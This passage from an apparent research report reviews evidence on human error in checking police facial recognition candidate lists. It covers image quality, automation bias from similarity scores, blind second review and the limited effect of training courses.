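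Experience does not seem to make reviewers more accurate. The passport officers in the 2015 study had between two months and 26 years of service, and White and colleagues found no relationship between length of service and accuracy. Individual scores ranged from 20% to 85%. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Passport Officers’ Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014), officers compared photographs with people standing in front of them. They accepted 14% of the photographs that showed someone else, and again experience did not predict accuracy. One plausible reason is that officers seldom find out about their mistakes, so they cannot learn from them.

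Confidence is a better guide to accuracy in some people than in others. When Merino and colleagues gave 100 untrained people increasingly coarse images, accuracy fell from 66% to 36%, but a measure of certainty fell only from 79% to 71%. Specialists seem to judge their own accuracy better. In *Forensic facial examiners versus super-recognizers*, Hahn, Tang and colleagues (2022) found that the more confident people in both groups were also more accurate. In the 2018 test, examiners gave the highest same-person rating to only 0.9% of the different-person pairs, or about four judgements out of 456. Super-recognisers made this error about as rarely, but they were more likely than examiners to say with full confidence that two pictures of the same person showed different people.

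A supervisor could reasonably give some weight to an examiner's finding of "strong support" when the images are good, but an untrained investigator's certainty about a blurred still deserves very little.

### Poor images and faces of another race

The test by Merino and colleagues is the most useful for understanding the effect of resolution, because they varied the number of pixels between the eyes. Participants compared a sharp police photograph with a degraded one, in 320 pairs that had been difficult for an algorithm.

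| Pixels between the eyes | People's accuracy | Accuracy on different-person pairs | Algorithm's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 66.2% | 68.2% | 96.9% |
| 20 | 63.5% | 63.5% | 98.4% |
| 15 | 58.3% | 62.5% | 100% |
| 10 | 50.7% | 57.4% | 95.3% |
| 5 | 35.9% | 42.7% | 26.6% |

The results below 50% are probably due to "unsure" not counting as a correct answer, so they do not mean that people accepted most of the wrong faces. The drop is still large. The algorithm also did well at 10 pixels, where people were close to chance. A police search could therefore return the right person from an image too coarse for anyone to check, leaving the reviewer no sound basis for accepting or rejecting the result.

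Expertise helps less as the image gets worse. Merino and colleagues describe a 2015 experiment in which Norell and colleagues asked 17 forensic experts to compare studio portraits with surveillance images. The experts' accuracy fell from 94–99% on the best images to 45–54% on the worst. The high scores of examiners in the passport and 2018 tests are therefore weak evidence of how well they would do with the pictures police often have.

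Psychologists have generally found that people make more matching errors with faces of another ethnicity. In the passport study, however, participants did better with non-Caucasian targets (52.3% correct) than with Caucasian ones (48.1%). White and colleagues suggest that the software was responsible. About three-quarters of Australian passport holders are Caucasian, so the software had many more people to choose from when it looked for Caucasian lookalikes, and probably found closer ones. In a database with a different make-up, the result could be reversed. In a 2024 test, which Merino and colleagues also summarise, Jeckeln and colleagues gave difficult pairs of Black and White faces to 105 untrained people, about half of them Black and half White. Both groups did poorly, with median accuracy between 56% and 64%.

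The National Physical Laboratory found a roughly hundredfold gap between Black and White women in the software's rate of false candidates at a threshold of 0.80. A reviewer who judged all faces equally well would not remove such disparities, because they would wrongly accept the same proportion of false candidates from each group.

### From the laboratory to casework

The best evidence on whether laboratory skill carries over to police work comes from a study of 270 Berlin police officers, *Demonstrating the Super-Recognizer advantage for law enforcement* (Ramon and Vowels, 2026). The officers had taken three laboratory tests and five tests built from authentic police material. The 68 who met the laboratory standard for super-recognisers did better as a group on all five police tests, by 0.42 to 1.34 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen super-recogniser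 would beat a randomly chosen colleague about 62% of the time on the test with the smallest gap and 83% on the test with the largest. Skill carried over, but the laboratory tests were not sensitive enough to identify reliably which individual officers would do well.

Error rates in tests can't be taken as error rates in casework, because some differences between the two make errors more likely and others make them less likely. Poorer images almost certainly make errors more common in casework. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (2025) makes this point about the tests in which examiners averaged around 30% errors, all of which used better pictures than police typically have.

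More time should help, but only if reviewers use it. The students in the first passport experiment had no time limit for each list, but they took about ten seconds and were wrong more than half the time. A busy officer may do the same. *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* (2018) cites experiments in which people became worse at recognizing that two photos showed different people during long sessions and under time pressure. Hurried people also rely more on automated advice, according to *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (2025).

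Investigators also know things about the case that participants did not. Learning that a candidate is much taller than the man in the footage, or was in prison that day, can expose a mistake that the faces alone would not. But a reviewer who knows before the comparison that the candidate has a record for similar thefts may see a strong likeness where there is little. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* (2025) lists the seriousness of the crime and the pressure to solve it as other possible influences. Whether case information makes reviewers more or less accurate overall probably depends on when they learn it.

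Being able to drop a lead ought to reduce police reviewers' errors. They can record an inconclusive result and ask for better footage, while participants in the second passport experiment had to answer within 18 seconds. But an investigator with no other suspect has a strong reason to name someone, whereas the participants gained nothing by doing so.

The share of wrong picks depends heavily on how often the right person is in the gallery, as it does with the software's own errors. At the estimated rates for specialist examiners, if the right person were on half of the lists from 1,000 searches, examiners would pick about 335 right people and 175 wrong ones, so about a third of their picks would be wrong. If the right person were on only 100 lists, they would pick about 67 right people and 251 wrong ones, so almost four-fifths would be wrong. In practice, though, reviewers who rarely see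 a true match might become more inclined to reject everyone, which would reduce wrong picks and increase misses.

No police agency appears to publish an error rate for lone reviewers, and one would be difficult to calculate from ordinary case records. If a reviewer rejects the right person, nobody is likely to find out. If an investigator drops a lead, the candidate may have been innocent, or may have been the offender in a case with too little evidence. Convictions could confirm some picks, but only in cases that got that far. A count of known wrongful arrests leaves out the mistakes that police caught or never discovered, and there is no reliable total of reviews to divide it by. When a reviewer works alone, there is also no second opinion on file to compare with the first.

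Agencies also face little pressure to find out how often their reviewers are wrong. Edakoth and colleagues note that the international standards for testing biometric systems cover the algorithm but leave out human review, as the National Physical Laboratory's evaluation did. In 2015, White and colleagues suggested inserting searches with known answers into reviewers' normal work. A police force could include some lists on which every candidate is innocent and count how often reviewers pick someone from those lists.

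## Hiding the software's score and adding an independent second reviewer

Police forces can limit what a reviewer sees besides the photographs and have a second person repeat the comparison. Many facial recognition systems show a similarity score for each candidate, and often personal details such as previous arrests. Experiments have found that both can make two faces look more alike. The second reviewer may catch the resulting mistakes, but is less likely to if they know the first reviewer's decision.

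### How a suggested answer affects the comparison

Automation bias is the tendency to accept what a machine suggests and discount evidence against it. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, measured it with a paper test of 12 difficult pairs of faces, given to 376 volunteers in Maryland. One group saw only the faces. The other two groups also saw each pair labelled "same person" or "different people". The researchers told one of these groups that a computer had made the decision and the other that a human had. The labels were uninformative, because each pair carried one label for half of the volunteers who saw labels and the opposite label for the rest.

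| Label on the pair | Wrongly accepted pairs of different people | Correctly accepted pairs of the same person | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | 70% | 75% |
| "Same person" | 25% | 72% | 73% |
| "Different people" | 17% | 66% | 75% |

The labels changed the kind of mistakes volunteers made but hardly changed their overall accuracy. Volunteers wrongly accepted eight more of every 100 pairs of different people when the label was "same" than when it was "different". An agency that tracked only overall accuracy would miss this effect.

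The researchers analysed the answers with signal detection theory, which measures sensitivity and criterion separately, whereas a simple score combines them. Sensitivity is how well someone can tell matching pairs from non-matching ones, and the criterion is how alike two faces must look before that person says "same". The labels had no clear effect on sensitivity but shifted the criterion. People told "same" seem to have seen the differences about as well as anyone else but accepted a weaker resemblance.

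This result conflicts with an earlier explanation. *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* also reported that accuracy fell when on-screen labels were wrong, and suggested that the labels might have drawn people's attention away from the faces. If that were the main cause, telling reviewers to look more carefully might solve the problem. It is less likely to help if they are already looking carefully and have unknowingly lowered their standard. According to *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, people in the earlier experiments followed the labels even when told to ignore them.

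People also rely more on the algorithm's answer when the comparison is harder. *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* (Barragan, Howard and colleagues, 2022) found this effect when the faces were masked. A blurred CCTV still probably has a similar effect, since it also gives the reviewer less facial detail to compare.

### Why people did worse than the software that advised them

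The labels in Howard and colleagues' test were right only half the time, far less often than modern software. *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks* (Carragher and Hancock, 2022) tested people with much more accurate advice. Participants judged 84 pairs of faces without help, then another 84 with an answer from simulated software on the screen. The researchers based the answers on a real algorithm, which had got every pair right, and added a few errors on the pairs that were hardest for it.

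In the first of five experiments, the software was right on 97.6% of pairs, and the researchers told participants so. The accuracy of the 53 people who saw its answers rose from 75% to 83%, while a control group stayed at 75%. Someone who copied the software would have made two mistakes in the second half. Those who saw its answers averaged about 14, so at least 12 came from overruling a correct answer.

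Participants also followed the software when it was wrong. When it labelled two different people as the same person, accuracy on those pairs fell by 15 percentage points, compared with three points in the control group. The test included only two such pairs, so the size of the fall is uncertain. In a later experiment, the researchers placed the software's errors on pairs that about nine in ten people judge correctly without help, and participants still often failed to correct them.

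Neither adding a similarity value to the software's answer nor telling people how accurate the software was made a significant difference to how much they improved. When the software was right on only 55% of pairs, people did no better or worse than before, even if they had not been told its accuracy. They seem to have realized that it was unreliable, but they could not tell which of its answers were wrong.

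Carragher, Sturman and Hancock (2024), in *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, tested another 160 people with software that was 95% accurate. Again, most people improved, but average accuracy stayed below that of the software alone. Those who trusted automation more than their own judgement improved most, and a few people reached 100% accuracy.

Police reviewers have less reason to trust the software than the participants in Carragher and Hancock's test, who were checking advice that was nearly always right. A police reviewer checks a list of faces that the software picked for their resemblance to the probe, and almost all of them belong to innocent people. A reviewer who learned to defer to the software in that test would do badly on such a list.

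### Random scores and criminal records

The experiment closest to police work is *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, in which Stewart and Kukucka asked 149 members of the public to act as facial examiners. In each of two searches, participants compared a surveillance image of a suspect with three candidates, rated how similar each one looked on a scale from 1 to 7, and then picked one or none. All the candidates were lookalikes the researchers found online, so anyone who picked a candidate was wrong.

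In one search, the researchers randomly assigned the candidates "biometric confidence scores" of 98, 90 and 84. In the other, they randomly described one candidate as having convictions for similar crimes, one as having been in prison when the crime happened, and one as a former member of the Coast Guard.

| Information shown with the candidate | Average similarity rating | Share of wrong picks |
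|---|---|---|
| Score of 98 | 4.21 | 34.5% |
| Score of 90 | 3.58 | 31.8% |
| Score of 84 | 3.20 | 33.6% |
| Convictions for similar crimes | 3.53 | 51.2% |
| In prison at the time | 3.22 | 26.2% |
| Served in the Coast Guard | 3.14 | 22.6% |

The scores changed how similar participants rated the faces, but not whom they picked. The criminal record had a smaller effect on the ratings but a large effect on the choice, and participants picked the man with the record about half the time. More than a quarter of the time, they picked a man who could not have committed the crime. Stewart and Kukucka suspect that some participants noticed the word "prison" and missed the dates.

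The suspect and candidates were all White in the search with scores and all Black in the search with personal details. Most participants were White, so they may have found the Black faces harder to compare. The results therefore don't establish that criminal records are harmful and scores are not. The candidate with a score of 98 also always came first on the page, so its position may explain part of the difference in ratings.

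Training may not protect reviewers from these effects. Stewart and Kukucka describe two experiments with fingerprint examiners, who also check ranked lists from a computer. In one, the researchers secretly shuffled the lists, and examiners spent longer on whichever print came first and were more likely to call it a match. In the other, examiners changed 17% of their earlier judgements after hearing that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi. Faces differ from fingerprints, but the sources of bias are much the same.

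### What to hide, and when to reveal it

The simplest remedy is to hide the scores and shuffle the candidates. But reviewers then lose the software's ranking, which the National Physical Laboratory's test showed is useful when the images are good. *Automated face recognition assists with low‑prevalence face identity mismatches* also found that software can help people notice the occasional pair that does not match, although it can bias them too.

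But the reviewer's hardest decision is usually whether the offender is on the list at all, and rank does not help with that, since every list has a top candidate. A score is more informative, but it is not the probability of a match. Stewart and Kukucka suggest hiding this information only until reviewers have recorded a decision, then showing them the scores. Reviewers can change their minds, but the record keeps both answers, so an auditor can see how often the scores changed the decision.

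The direct evidence for hiding scores is weak. In the Italian experiment on the layout of 50-face lists described earlier, Naser and colleagues also varied whether people saw similarity percentages. Of the 180 participants, a third saw no percentages, a third saw them, and a third saw them but were told to ignore them. When the right person was not on the list, the three groups wrongly picked someone about 31%, 38% and 40% of the time, averaged across the layouts. These differences were not statistically significant, and with groups this small, hiding percentages could have a modest benefit or none. The study did not test hiding the ranking.

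It gives even less support for leaving the scores on the screen with a warning to ignore them. When candidates appeared one at a time, people told to ignore the percentages opened about 47 side-by-side comparisons during the test, compared with about 27 in the other groups. They were no more accurate, so trying to ignore a score seems to add effort without improving the decision.

The *Biometric Technology Report* (2024), from the US Departments of Homeland Security and Justice and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, recommends that agencies consider giving reviewers an unranked list, or making scores available without showing them by default. It also suggests a ranked list with scores and a caution that the top candidate is not necessarily the best. Judging by the experiments with labels and percentages, the caution is the weaker safeguard. The guidance was never binding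 on local police, and the Justice Department has archived it with a notice that it may be out of date.

The report's other recommendations include:

- **Threshold:** The system should return nobody if no candidate reaches a minimum score. Police should override this only in emergencies, such as when someone's life is at risk, and should check the threshold against independent tests on suitable images.
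- **Several candidates:** A reviewer should examine all the top candidates before choosing one. If only one person passes the threshold, the system should warn the operator not to treat that person as a confirmed match.
- **More than one reviewer:** Agencies should consider using several independent reviewers whenever possible.

A strict threshold leaves fewer innocent candidates, but they are closer lookalikes. The reviewer may also think that anyone who passed it is probably guilty. The warning about a single candidate is therefore sensible, though it may not have much effect on its own.

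Seeing several candidates also helps a reviewer judge how much a resemblance proves. A reviewer who sees only one face has to decide whether it is similar enough, with little to compare it against. If four other people have the same nose and chin, the reviewer can see that these features prove little. But the reviewer may then pick the most similar of the five even though none is right. Stewart and Kukucka therefore suggest reminding reviewers that the offender may be absent. They also suggest showing candidates one at a time, as police often do with eyewitnesses, but Naser and colleagues found more wrong picks with that layout. Because the Italian test involved memory, it is hard to say which advice is better for reviewers who can keep the probe in view.

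A more promising idea, from Stewart and Kukucka, is to add photographs of people who cannot be the offender, such as lookalikes who died before the crime. If a reviewer picks one of them, the agency knows at once the pick is wrong. It could use these picks to estimate how often its reviewers are wrong, although it would have to make sure the added photographs did not stand out.

Case details can help a reviewer catch a mistake, but they can also cause one if the reviewer learns them too early. The reviewer should therefore record what the photographs show before learning details such as height or proof that the candidate was in prison at the time of the crime. A criminal record should play no part in the comparison. If it influences the reviewer's judgment of resemblance and the investigator then cites it as supporting evidence, it is counted twice and the case looks stronger than it is.

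### Who checks the first reviewer

Agencies use "second review" to describe very different checks. A supervisor's sign-off may only confirm that the search had a proper purpose and that the paperwork is complete. This can stop a search with an unsuitable image, but a supervisor who doesn't compare the faces can't discover that the candidate is the wrong person.

A colleague who compares the images may notice something the first reviewer missed. But if the colleague knows that the first reviewer found a match, that knowledge works like the labels in Howard and colleagues' experiment, where a human's answer influenced volunteers just as much as a computer's. Changing the label from "different" to "same" raised wrong acceptances by 8.3 percentage points when it came from a human and 8.7 when it came from a computer, although more volunteers said they distrusted other people's ability to identify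 someone than a computer's. A colleague, perhaps a more senior one, could well have more influence than an anonymous stranger.

In blind verification, the second reviewer does not know the first one's conclusion. If the first reviewer forwards one candidate from a list of 50, the second can easily guess that the first considered it a match. If only searches with a match go to a second reviewer, the second can guess that the first found one. To keep the check blind, the agency has to send the whole list and include some lists from which the first reviewer picked nobody.

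### How much a second opinion reduces mistakes

Suppose each of two reviewers wrongly accepts a particular kind of lookalike with probability p. If their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that both accept is p × p. If they tend to make the same mistakes, it is higher:

probability that both wrongly accept = p² + r × p(1 − p)

Here r is the correlation between the two reviewers' errors. It is 0 if a mistake by one makes a mistake by the other no more or less likely, and 1 if they always make the same mistakes. With p = 0.2 and r = 0.5, the calculation is 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.12.

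| Correlation (r) | Both accept the wrong person | Share of the first reviewer's mistakes that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 80% |
| 0.25 | 8% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 40% |
| 0.75 | 16% | 20% |
| 1 | 20% | None |

An agency that assumes two reviewers make errors independently would expect adding the second to cut wrong acceptances from 20% to 4%. If the correlation between their errors (r) is 0.5, the rate would fall only to 12%, three times what the agency expected.

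Knowing the first reviewer's answer can raise the correlation r. If the second reviewer copies that answer half the time and makes an independent comparison the other half, r is 0.5. Blind verification removes this source of correlation.

It does not remove the other main source of shared errors, which is that both reviewers are looking at the same lookalike. Suppose one wrong candidate in five is such a close double that 80% of reviewers accept him, while only 5% accept each of the others. On average, a reviewer still accepts 20% of wrong candidates. But two reviewers who never communicate will both accept about 13% of them, because the close doubles often fool both. That is equivalent to an r of about 0.56. Bad images have the same effect, since a shadow that looks like a scar to one reviewer will probably look like one to the other.

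This happens with real photographs. White, Burton and colleagues (2013) found in *Crowd effects in unfamiliar face matching* that people consistently rated some pairs of different people as more alike than some pairs of the same person. Adding reviewers can't correct a mistake that most of them share. A better image, or evidence unrelated to the face, is much more likely to correct it.

### Combining separate answers

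White, Burton and colleagues also measured how much pooling people's answers improves accuracy. They combined answers that people had given separately into groups of different sizes, so no member of a group could influence another.

They first took yes-or-no answers from 300 people and let the majority decide. Groups of four did better than individuals, and groups of 64 got 99.5% of the face pairs right. Groups of two did worse than individuals, probably because the researchers counted a tie as "same", so one mistaken "same" was enough for the group to accept two different people as a match. If each reviewer wrongly answers "same" 20% of the time and their errors are independent, that rule would accept the wrong person 36% of the time, compared with 4% if both must agree. A force that adds a second reviewer therefore needs a rule for disagreements, and letting the more confident person decide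 could make decisions less accurate.

The researchers then asked people for ratings and averaged them, which worked even for groups of two. The table gives the area under the curve, the measure used earlier to compare examiners with students, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Test and question | One person | Two people | Four people | Eight people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harder pairs, "how similar are these images?" | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
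| Harder pairs, "how likely is it that they show the same person?" | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.97 |

The wording of the question mattered about as much as adding a second reviewer. One person who rated how likely the photographs were to show the same person did slightly better than two who rated how similar they looked. Lighting and pose can make two photographs of one man look different, and people seem to allow for this when asked about identity. A review form should therefore ask about identity, preferably on a scale, so that a coordinator can tell whether two reviewers are confident or hesitant.

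All of these people were untrained and viewed fairly good photographs. But the benefit extends to trained examiners, since Phillips and colleagues' results for them, described earlier, also came from averaging separate ratings.

The effect of having two people work together is less clear. Howard and colleagues summarise a 2015 study by Dowsett and Burton in which pairs matched faces better than individuals. But the better member's ability limited how well a pair did, and pairs could fall short of what two people with independent errors should achieve. Discussion can help a weak reviewer learn from a strong one, but it can also let one person talk the other into a mistake, so it makes sense for both to write down their answers first.

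### A procedure for two examiners

A unit with two examiners and a coordinator could put these findings into practice fairly simply. The coordinator checks that the probe is usable and runs the search with a tested threshold, then shuffles the candidates and removes their scores, names and criminal records. The first examiner describes the face in the probe, compares it with every candidate, and records a conclusion with reasons.

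The second examiner receives the same original image and the full list in a different order. The file doesn't show whether the first examiner picked anyone. The coordinator then compares the two records. Howard and colleagues mention a similar arrangement in which examiners decide without seeing the algorithm's answer and a third party combines the results.

If both examiners support the same candidate, the coordinator shows them the scores and any relevant details, such as height. They may revise their conclusions, but the originals stay on file. If the examiners disagree, the coordinator looks for a better image or asks a third examiner, who also works blind. The first two examiners can discuss the case at this point, as long as nobody later describes a conclusion they reach together as independent.

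The most visible drawback of a second review is the staff time it takes. Spending ten minutes on a second review of each of the roughly 25,000 monthly searches of the Police National Database would take about 4,200 extra hours a month, or roughly 28 full-time staff. Checking only the searches that produced a match, plus a sample of the rest, would take less time, and the second examiner still wouldn't know whether the first had found a match. In an emergency, police could act on one examiner's opinion while the second works, provided the investigator knows that the check is incomplete.

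A less visible drawback of requiring both examiners to agree is that some offenders are missed, because either examiner can fail to choose the right person. The earlier estimates for specialist examiners give a rough idea of how many. The table assumes 1,000 searches, with the right person on half of the lists. It also assumes that when both examiners choose wrongly, they choose the same person. In practice they would sometimes choose different people, so the figures for wrong people are upper limits.

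| | One examiner | Two who must agree, r = 0.5 | Two who must agree, r = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right people identified | 335 | 280 | 224 |
| Wrong people identified | 175 | 107 | 40 |
| Wrong people as a share of all identified | 34% | 28% | 15% |

If the two examiners' errors are independent, the second examiner removes most of the wrong people but also a third of the right ones. If their errors are correlated at r = 0.5, the unit loses fewer offenders, but more than a quarter of its leads still point to the wrong person. Whether a second review is worth the staff time depends partly on what investigators do with a lead. A wrong lead may only waste an afternoon if they always look for other evidence before an arrest, but otherwise it may put the wrong person in a cell for a night.

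A third examiner can recover many of the lost matches. If errors are independent and two of three examiners must agree, they find the right person on about 75% of the lists that include him, compared with 67% for one examiner and 45% for two who must agree. On lists of innocent people, they identify someone at most 18% of the time, compared with 27% for one examiner and 7% for two. The third examiner is needed only when the first two disagree, so this takes less work than three full reviews. These gains would also be smaller if the examiners' errors were correlated.

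Agencies can also use the test lists of innocent people suggested earlier to measure r. Suppose two examiners judge the same 200 lists, and each picks someone from 40 of them. If their errors were independent, they would both pick from about eight of the same lists. If they both pick from 24, r is 0.5, and the second review catches far fewer mistakes than the unit probably assumes. ISO/IEC's *Evaluation of examiner assisted biometric applications* (2015), a technical report from the international standards bodies, gives advice on testing the examiner and the software as one system, and lists bias and workload among the things to consider. It applies only to expert examiners, not to untrained investigators who check candidate lists alone.

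## What training covers and whether it improves accuracy

"Facial recognition training" may teach police officers how to operate the software, what the rules let them do with a result, or how to compare two faces. Some courses cover all three. Each type of training prevents different mistakes, and an agency can truthfully say all its users are trained even if none has practised comparing faces.

Software training teaches officers to choose a usable frame, check that the system has found the right face and read a similarity score correctly. It should prevent some of the unsuitable searches that UK inspectors found. But even a well-run search returns a list of similar faces, and knowing how the system works does little to help an officer tell them apart.

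Training in the rules covers who may search, for what purpose, and what officers must do before an arrest. Officers who follow it treat a candidate as a lead and look for other evidence, so a wrong match does less harm. Only training in comparing faces could make wrong matches less likely, and researchers have had trouble finding courses that achieve this.

### The roles in the US guide

OSAC's *Guide for Role Based Training in Facial Comparison* (2021), a draft standard, divides people who compare faces into three roles. A facial assessor makes quick comparisons, usually from good photographs or with the person present, as when an officer checks someone's identity with a mobile device. A facial reviewer goes through candidate lists to produce leads or intelligence. A facial examiner makes rigorous morphological comparisons, often for forensic use. The roles depend on the task rather than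 the job title, so a detective who picks someone from a candidate list is acting as a reviewer.

For each role, OSAC recommends awareness, competency or proficiency as the minimum level in several topics. Awareness means general familiarity with the methods and their limits. Competency means someone has demonstrated the necessary skills before working on cases alone. Proficiency means the agency keeps checking those skills afterwards, for example with regular tests.

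| Role | Basics of facial comparison | Tools and methods | Handling a case from evidence to report | Court evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessor without facial recognition software | Awareness | Awareness | Awareness | Awareness |
| Assessor with the software | Competency | Competency | Competency | Awareness |
| Facial reviewer | Proficiency | Proficiency | Proficiency | Competency |
| Facial examiner | Proficiency | Proficiency | Proficiency | Proficiency |
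| Supervisor | Competency | Awareness | Awareness | Awareness |

Under OSAC's guide, reviewers need almost as much training as examiners, and the only difference is in court evidence. The gap is wide in practice, partly because the guide leaves the detailed topics and length of training to each agency. It recommends an aptitude test before an agency hires or enrols anyone, a period of supervised casework or mentoring, and regular tests afterwards. For examiners, it also suggests a relevant degree or substantial experience. A short course alone would therefore not meet the guide's recommendations, even though the guide sets no minimum hours.

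According to the table, a supervisor needs only a general awareness of the tools and methods, which is another reason not to count a supervisor's signature as a second comparison.

### What courses contain

Towler, Kemp and colleagues (2019), in *Do professional facial image comparison training courses work?*, reviewed the materials of 11 courses. Government agencies in Australia, Finland, the UK and the US ran nine of them, and a biometrics company ran the other two. Most lasted one day. All 11 taught facial anatomy and feature-by-feature comparison, and gave trainees practice with feedback. Most also explained how lighting, lenses and camera distance change a face's appearance.

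Many of the courses taught trainees to sort faces into types, such as round or square, although earlier research had found that classifying face shapes did not improve accuracy. Fewer than half mentioned that comparing unfamiliar faces is difficult, and only two referred to studies of error rates. The researchers had only the slides and online modules, so instructors may have said more in the classroom.

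*When experience does not promote expertise* reports that courses for reviewers last between one hour and five days, and that the vast majority of training does not draw on research. A typical longer course runs online for 16 hours over four afternoons and is designed to meet FISWG's minimum for people who use a facial recognition system. It outlines history, anatomy, facial features and comparison methods. The FBI's Criminal Justice Information Services Division also trains police agencies in line with FISWG's guidance, according to *Facial feature prioritization by forensic specialists*.

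Examiners take more rigorous courses than reviewers and then work under senior colleagues, who tell them when a decision is wrong and where their analysis of the facial features failed. Reviewers rarely get this feedback, and for many of them the short course is their only training.

### Tests of four professional courses

Towler and colleagues tested four of the 11 courses by giving trainees face-matching tests before and after. Control groups took the same tests but spent the time between them on unrelated training or on material that had proved ineffective in earlier tests. A course counted as a success only if its trainees' scores improved more than the control group's.

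| Course | Trainees | Gain on clear photographs | Gain on harder photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two online courses, one hour each | 60 students | None | None |
| Classroom course, half a day | 204 staff at an Australian agency | None | None |
| Classroom course, three days | 32 staff at a UK police force | Small | None |

A small study can easily miss a real benefit, so the researchers also calculated how much more likely the scores were if the training had no effect than if it improved accuracy. They were between 33 and 111 times more likely for the online courses, and between five and 14 times more likely for the half-day course. This is fairly strong evidence that the short courses do not improve accuracy, at least for the kinds of photograph in the tests.

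The three-day course is the most relevant to police. It introduced the examiners' method to officers and civilian staff who work with custody photographs and CCTV. Afterwards they scored 93% on the Glasgow test of clear photographs, a statistically significant improvement. But on a test the force supplied to represent its casework, they scored 72%, while the untrained students in the control group scored 71%.

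The result may be because the casework images were too coarse to show the details that the course taught people to compare. A force that gets most of its images from CCTV would probably have the same problem. Examiners' ratings of individual features are also a better guide than other people's to whether two photographs show the same person, and the trainees did not develop this skill.

A study from the 1970s had a similar outcome. Woodhead, Baddeley and Simmonds tested a three-day course that taught police officers to note and exaggerate distinctive features, and the trained group did no better than the untrained one.

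### Feedback after every decision

Reviewers seldom get feedback in ordinary casework. White, Kemp and colleagues (2014), in *Feedback training for facial image comparison*, tested whether immediate feedback helps. They gave 84 students 40 pairs of faces from the Glasgow test. After each answer, they told half of the students whether it was correct, leaving the pair on the screen. Accuracy in the feedback group rose from 82% on the first eight pairs to 92% on the last eight. The other group began and ended at 85%.

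The students might have learned only the quirks of that set of photographs, so in a second experiment the researchers trained people on the Glasgow test and then tested them, without feedback, on strangers' faces in ordinary pictures from the internet. They screened 1,440 students and chose 56 who were very good at matching faces and 56 who were poor at it. Half of each group received feedback on 168 pairs.

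Among the poor matchers, those who had received feedback scored 0.86 standard deviations higher on the new faces than those who had not. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen poor matcher who had received feedback would outscore one who had not about 73% of the time. Feedback did not help the good matchers, so it seems most useful for bringing weak reviewers closer to the level of strong ones.

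All 11 courses in the 2019 review included feedback, but the short ones that the researchers tested still did not improve accuracy. They may have offered too little practice, since a few exercises at the end of a lecture involve far fewer than 168 corrected decisions. *You shall not pass*, a study of how people detect rare fake IDs, also found that feedback helped only in some circumstances.

An agency can't base this training on live cases, because it usually doesn't know the right answer when the reviewer decides. It would need a set of comparisons with known answers, ideally using its own CCTV stills and custody photographs and including people whose appearance has changed.

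### Teaching people where to look

Another approach is to find out which features experts use and teach beginners to focus on them. In earlier research, examiners' judgements of the ears and facial marks, such as moles and scars, were the best guide to identity. Untrained people paid more attention to the eyes and the shape of the face.

Towler, Keshwa and colleagues (2021), in *Diagnostic Feature Training Improves Face Matching Accuracy*, turned this into a set of slides that takes about six minutes to read. One group learned to compare ears and facial marks. A second group received similar slides that promoted the mouth and face shape, and a control group read about resolving conflicts. In the larger of two experiments, with 121 people recruited online, accuracy on the Glasgow test changed as follows:

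| What people learned to compare | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Ears and facial marks | 81% | 86% |
| Mouth and face shape | 81% | 74% |
| Nothing (control group) | 79% | 76% |

The ears-and-marks slides made people better at recognising when two photographs showed different people, but had no clear effect on pairs showing the same person. Getting better at different-person pairs is more valuable for police because it means they accept fewer innocent candidates. The benefit was weaker in the test where one photograph was of low quality. People still got better at spotting different faces, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly.

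The same method has since had mixed results. In *Masked face identification is improved by diagnostic feature training*, Carragher, Towler and colleagues (2022) found that a version lasting under two minutes raised accuracy by about 5% when faces were masked. But in *Face matching and metacognition*, Kramer (2023) gave the original slides to 113 people and a control course to another 107, and the slides did not improve accuracy. The percentage of correct answers fell slightly across the two groups. On a separate measure of how well people told matching from non-matching pairs, only the control group got worse, so the slides may have offset some tiredness or boredom. Kramer's study was larger than either of the 2021 experiments, so the 5-point gain in the table probably overestimates what a police force could expect.

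A fixed list of useful features may also be too simple. *Facial feature prioritization by forensic specialists*, published in October 2026, describes a test of 27 specialists from US federal agencies. They saw two people's faces and had to decide which person appeared in a third photograph. That photograph was covered, and they could uncover one feature at a time, such as the nose or the chin.

The specialists strongly preferred to see the ears, but they changed their choices according to which features looked different in the two visible faces. They were often right after seeing only one or two features. This doesn't show that two features are enough for a police reviewer, because the test deducted points for each extra feature and one of the two faces was always the right answer, whereas a candidate list may not include the right person.

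Teaching beginners to choose features this way may be difficult. The same paper describes an experiment by Dunn and colleagues in which people did better when the researchers directed them to the most useful features, but could not find those features on their own afterwards. A trainer could show reviewers many pairs of lookalikes and explain how the two faces in each pair differ, but it is unclear how well the reviewers would then match new faces. *Upright and inverted unfamiliar face-matching tasks* argues that scores on different face-matching tests are only weakly related, so training with one kind of test may improve only a narrow skill.

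How long these gains last is also unknown. The studies of professional courses, feedback, and training on ears and facial marks all tested people immediately after the training or within a day. To decide how often to repeat a course, a police force would have to retest its own staff over time.

### Does short training create false confidence?

According to Towler and colleagues, many organisations treat attendance at a course as proof of competence, and courts have accepted training as evidence of expertise. This is more worrying because trainees could not reliably tell whether a course had helped them. After the half-day course, 93% believed they had become more accurate, although they had not. In the control group, which had studied conflict resolution, 31% believed the same.

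In the 2021 experiment, 86% of those who had learned to rely on the mouth and face shape thought their accuracy had improved, when it had fallen by seven points. An agency that judges its training by feedback forms will learn almost nothing about whether the training works.

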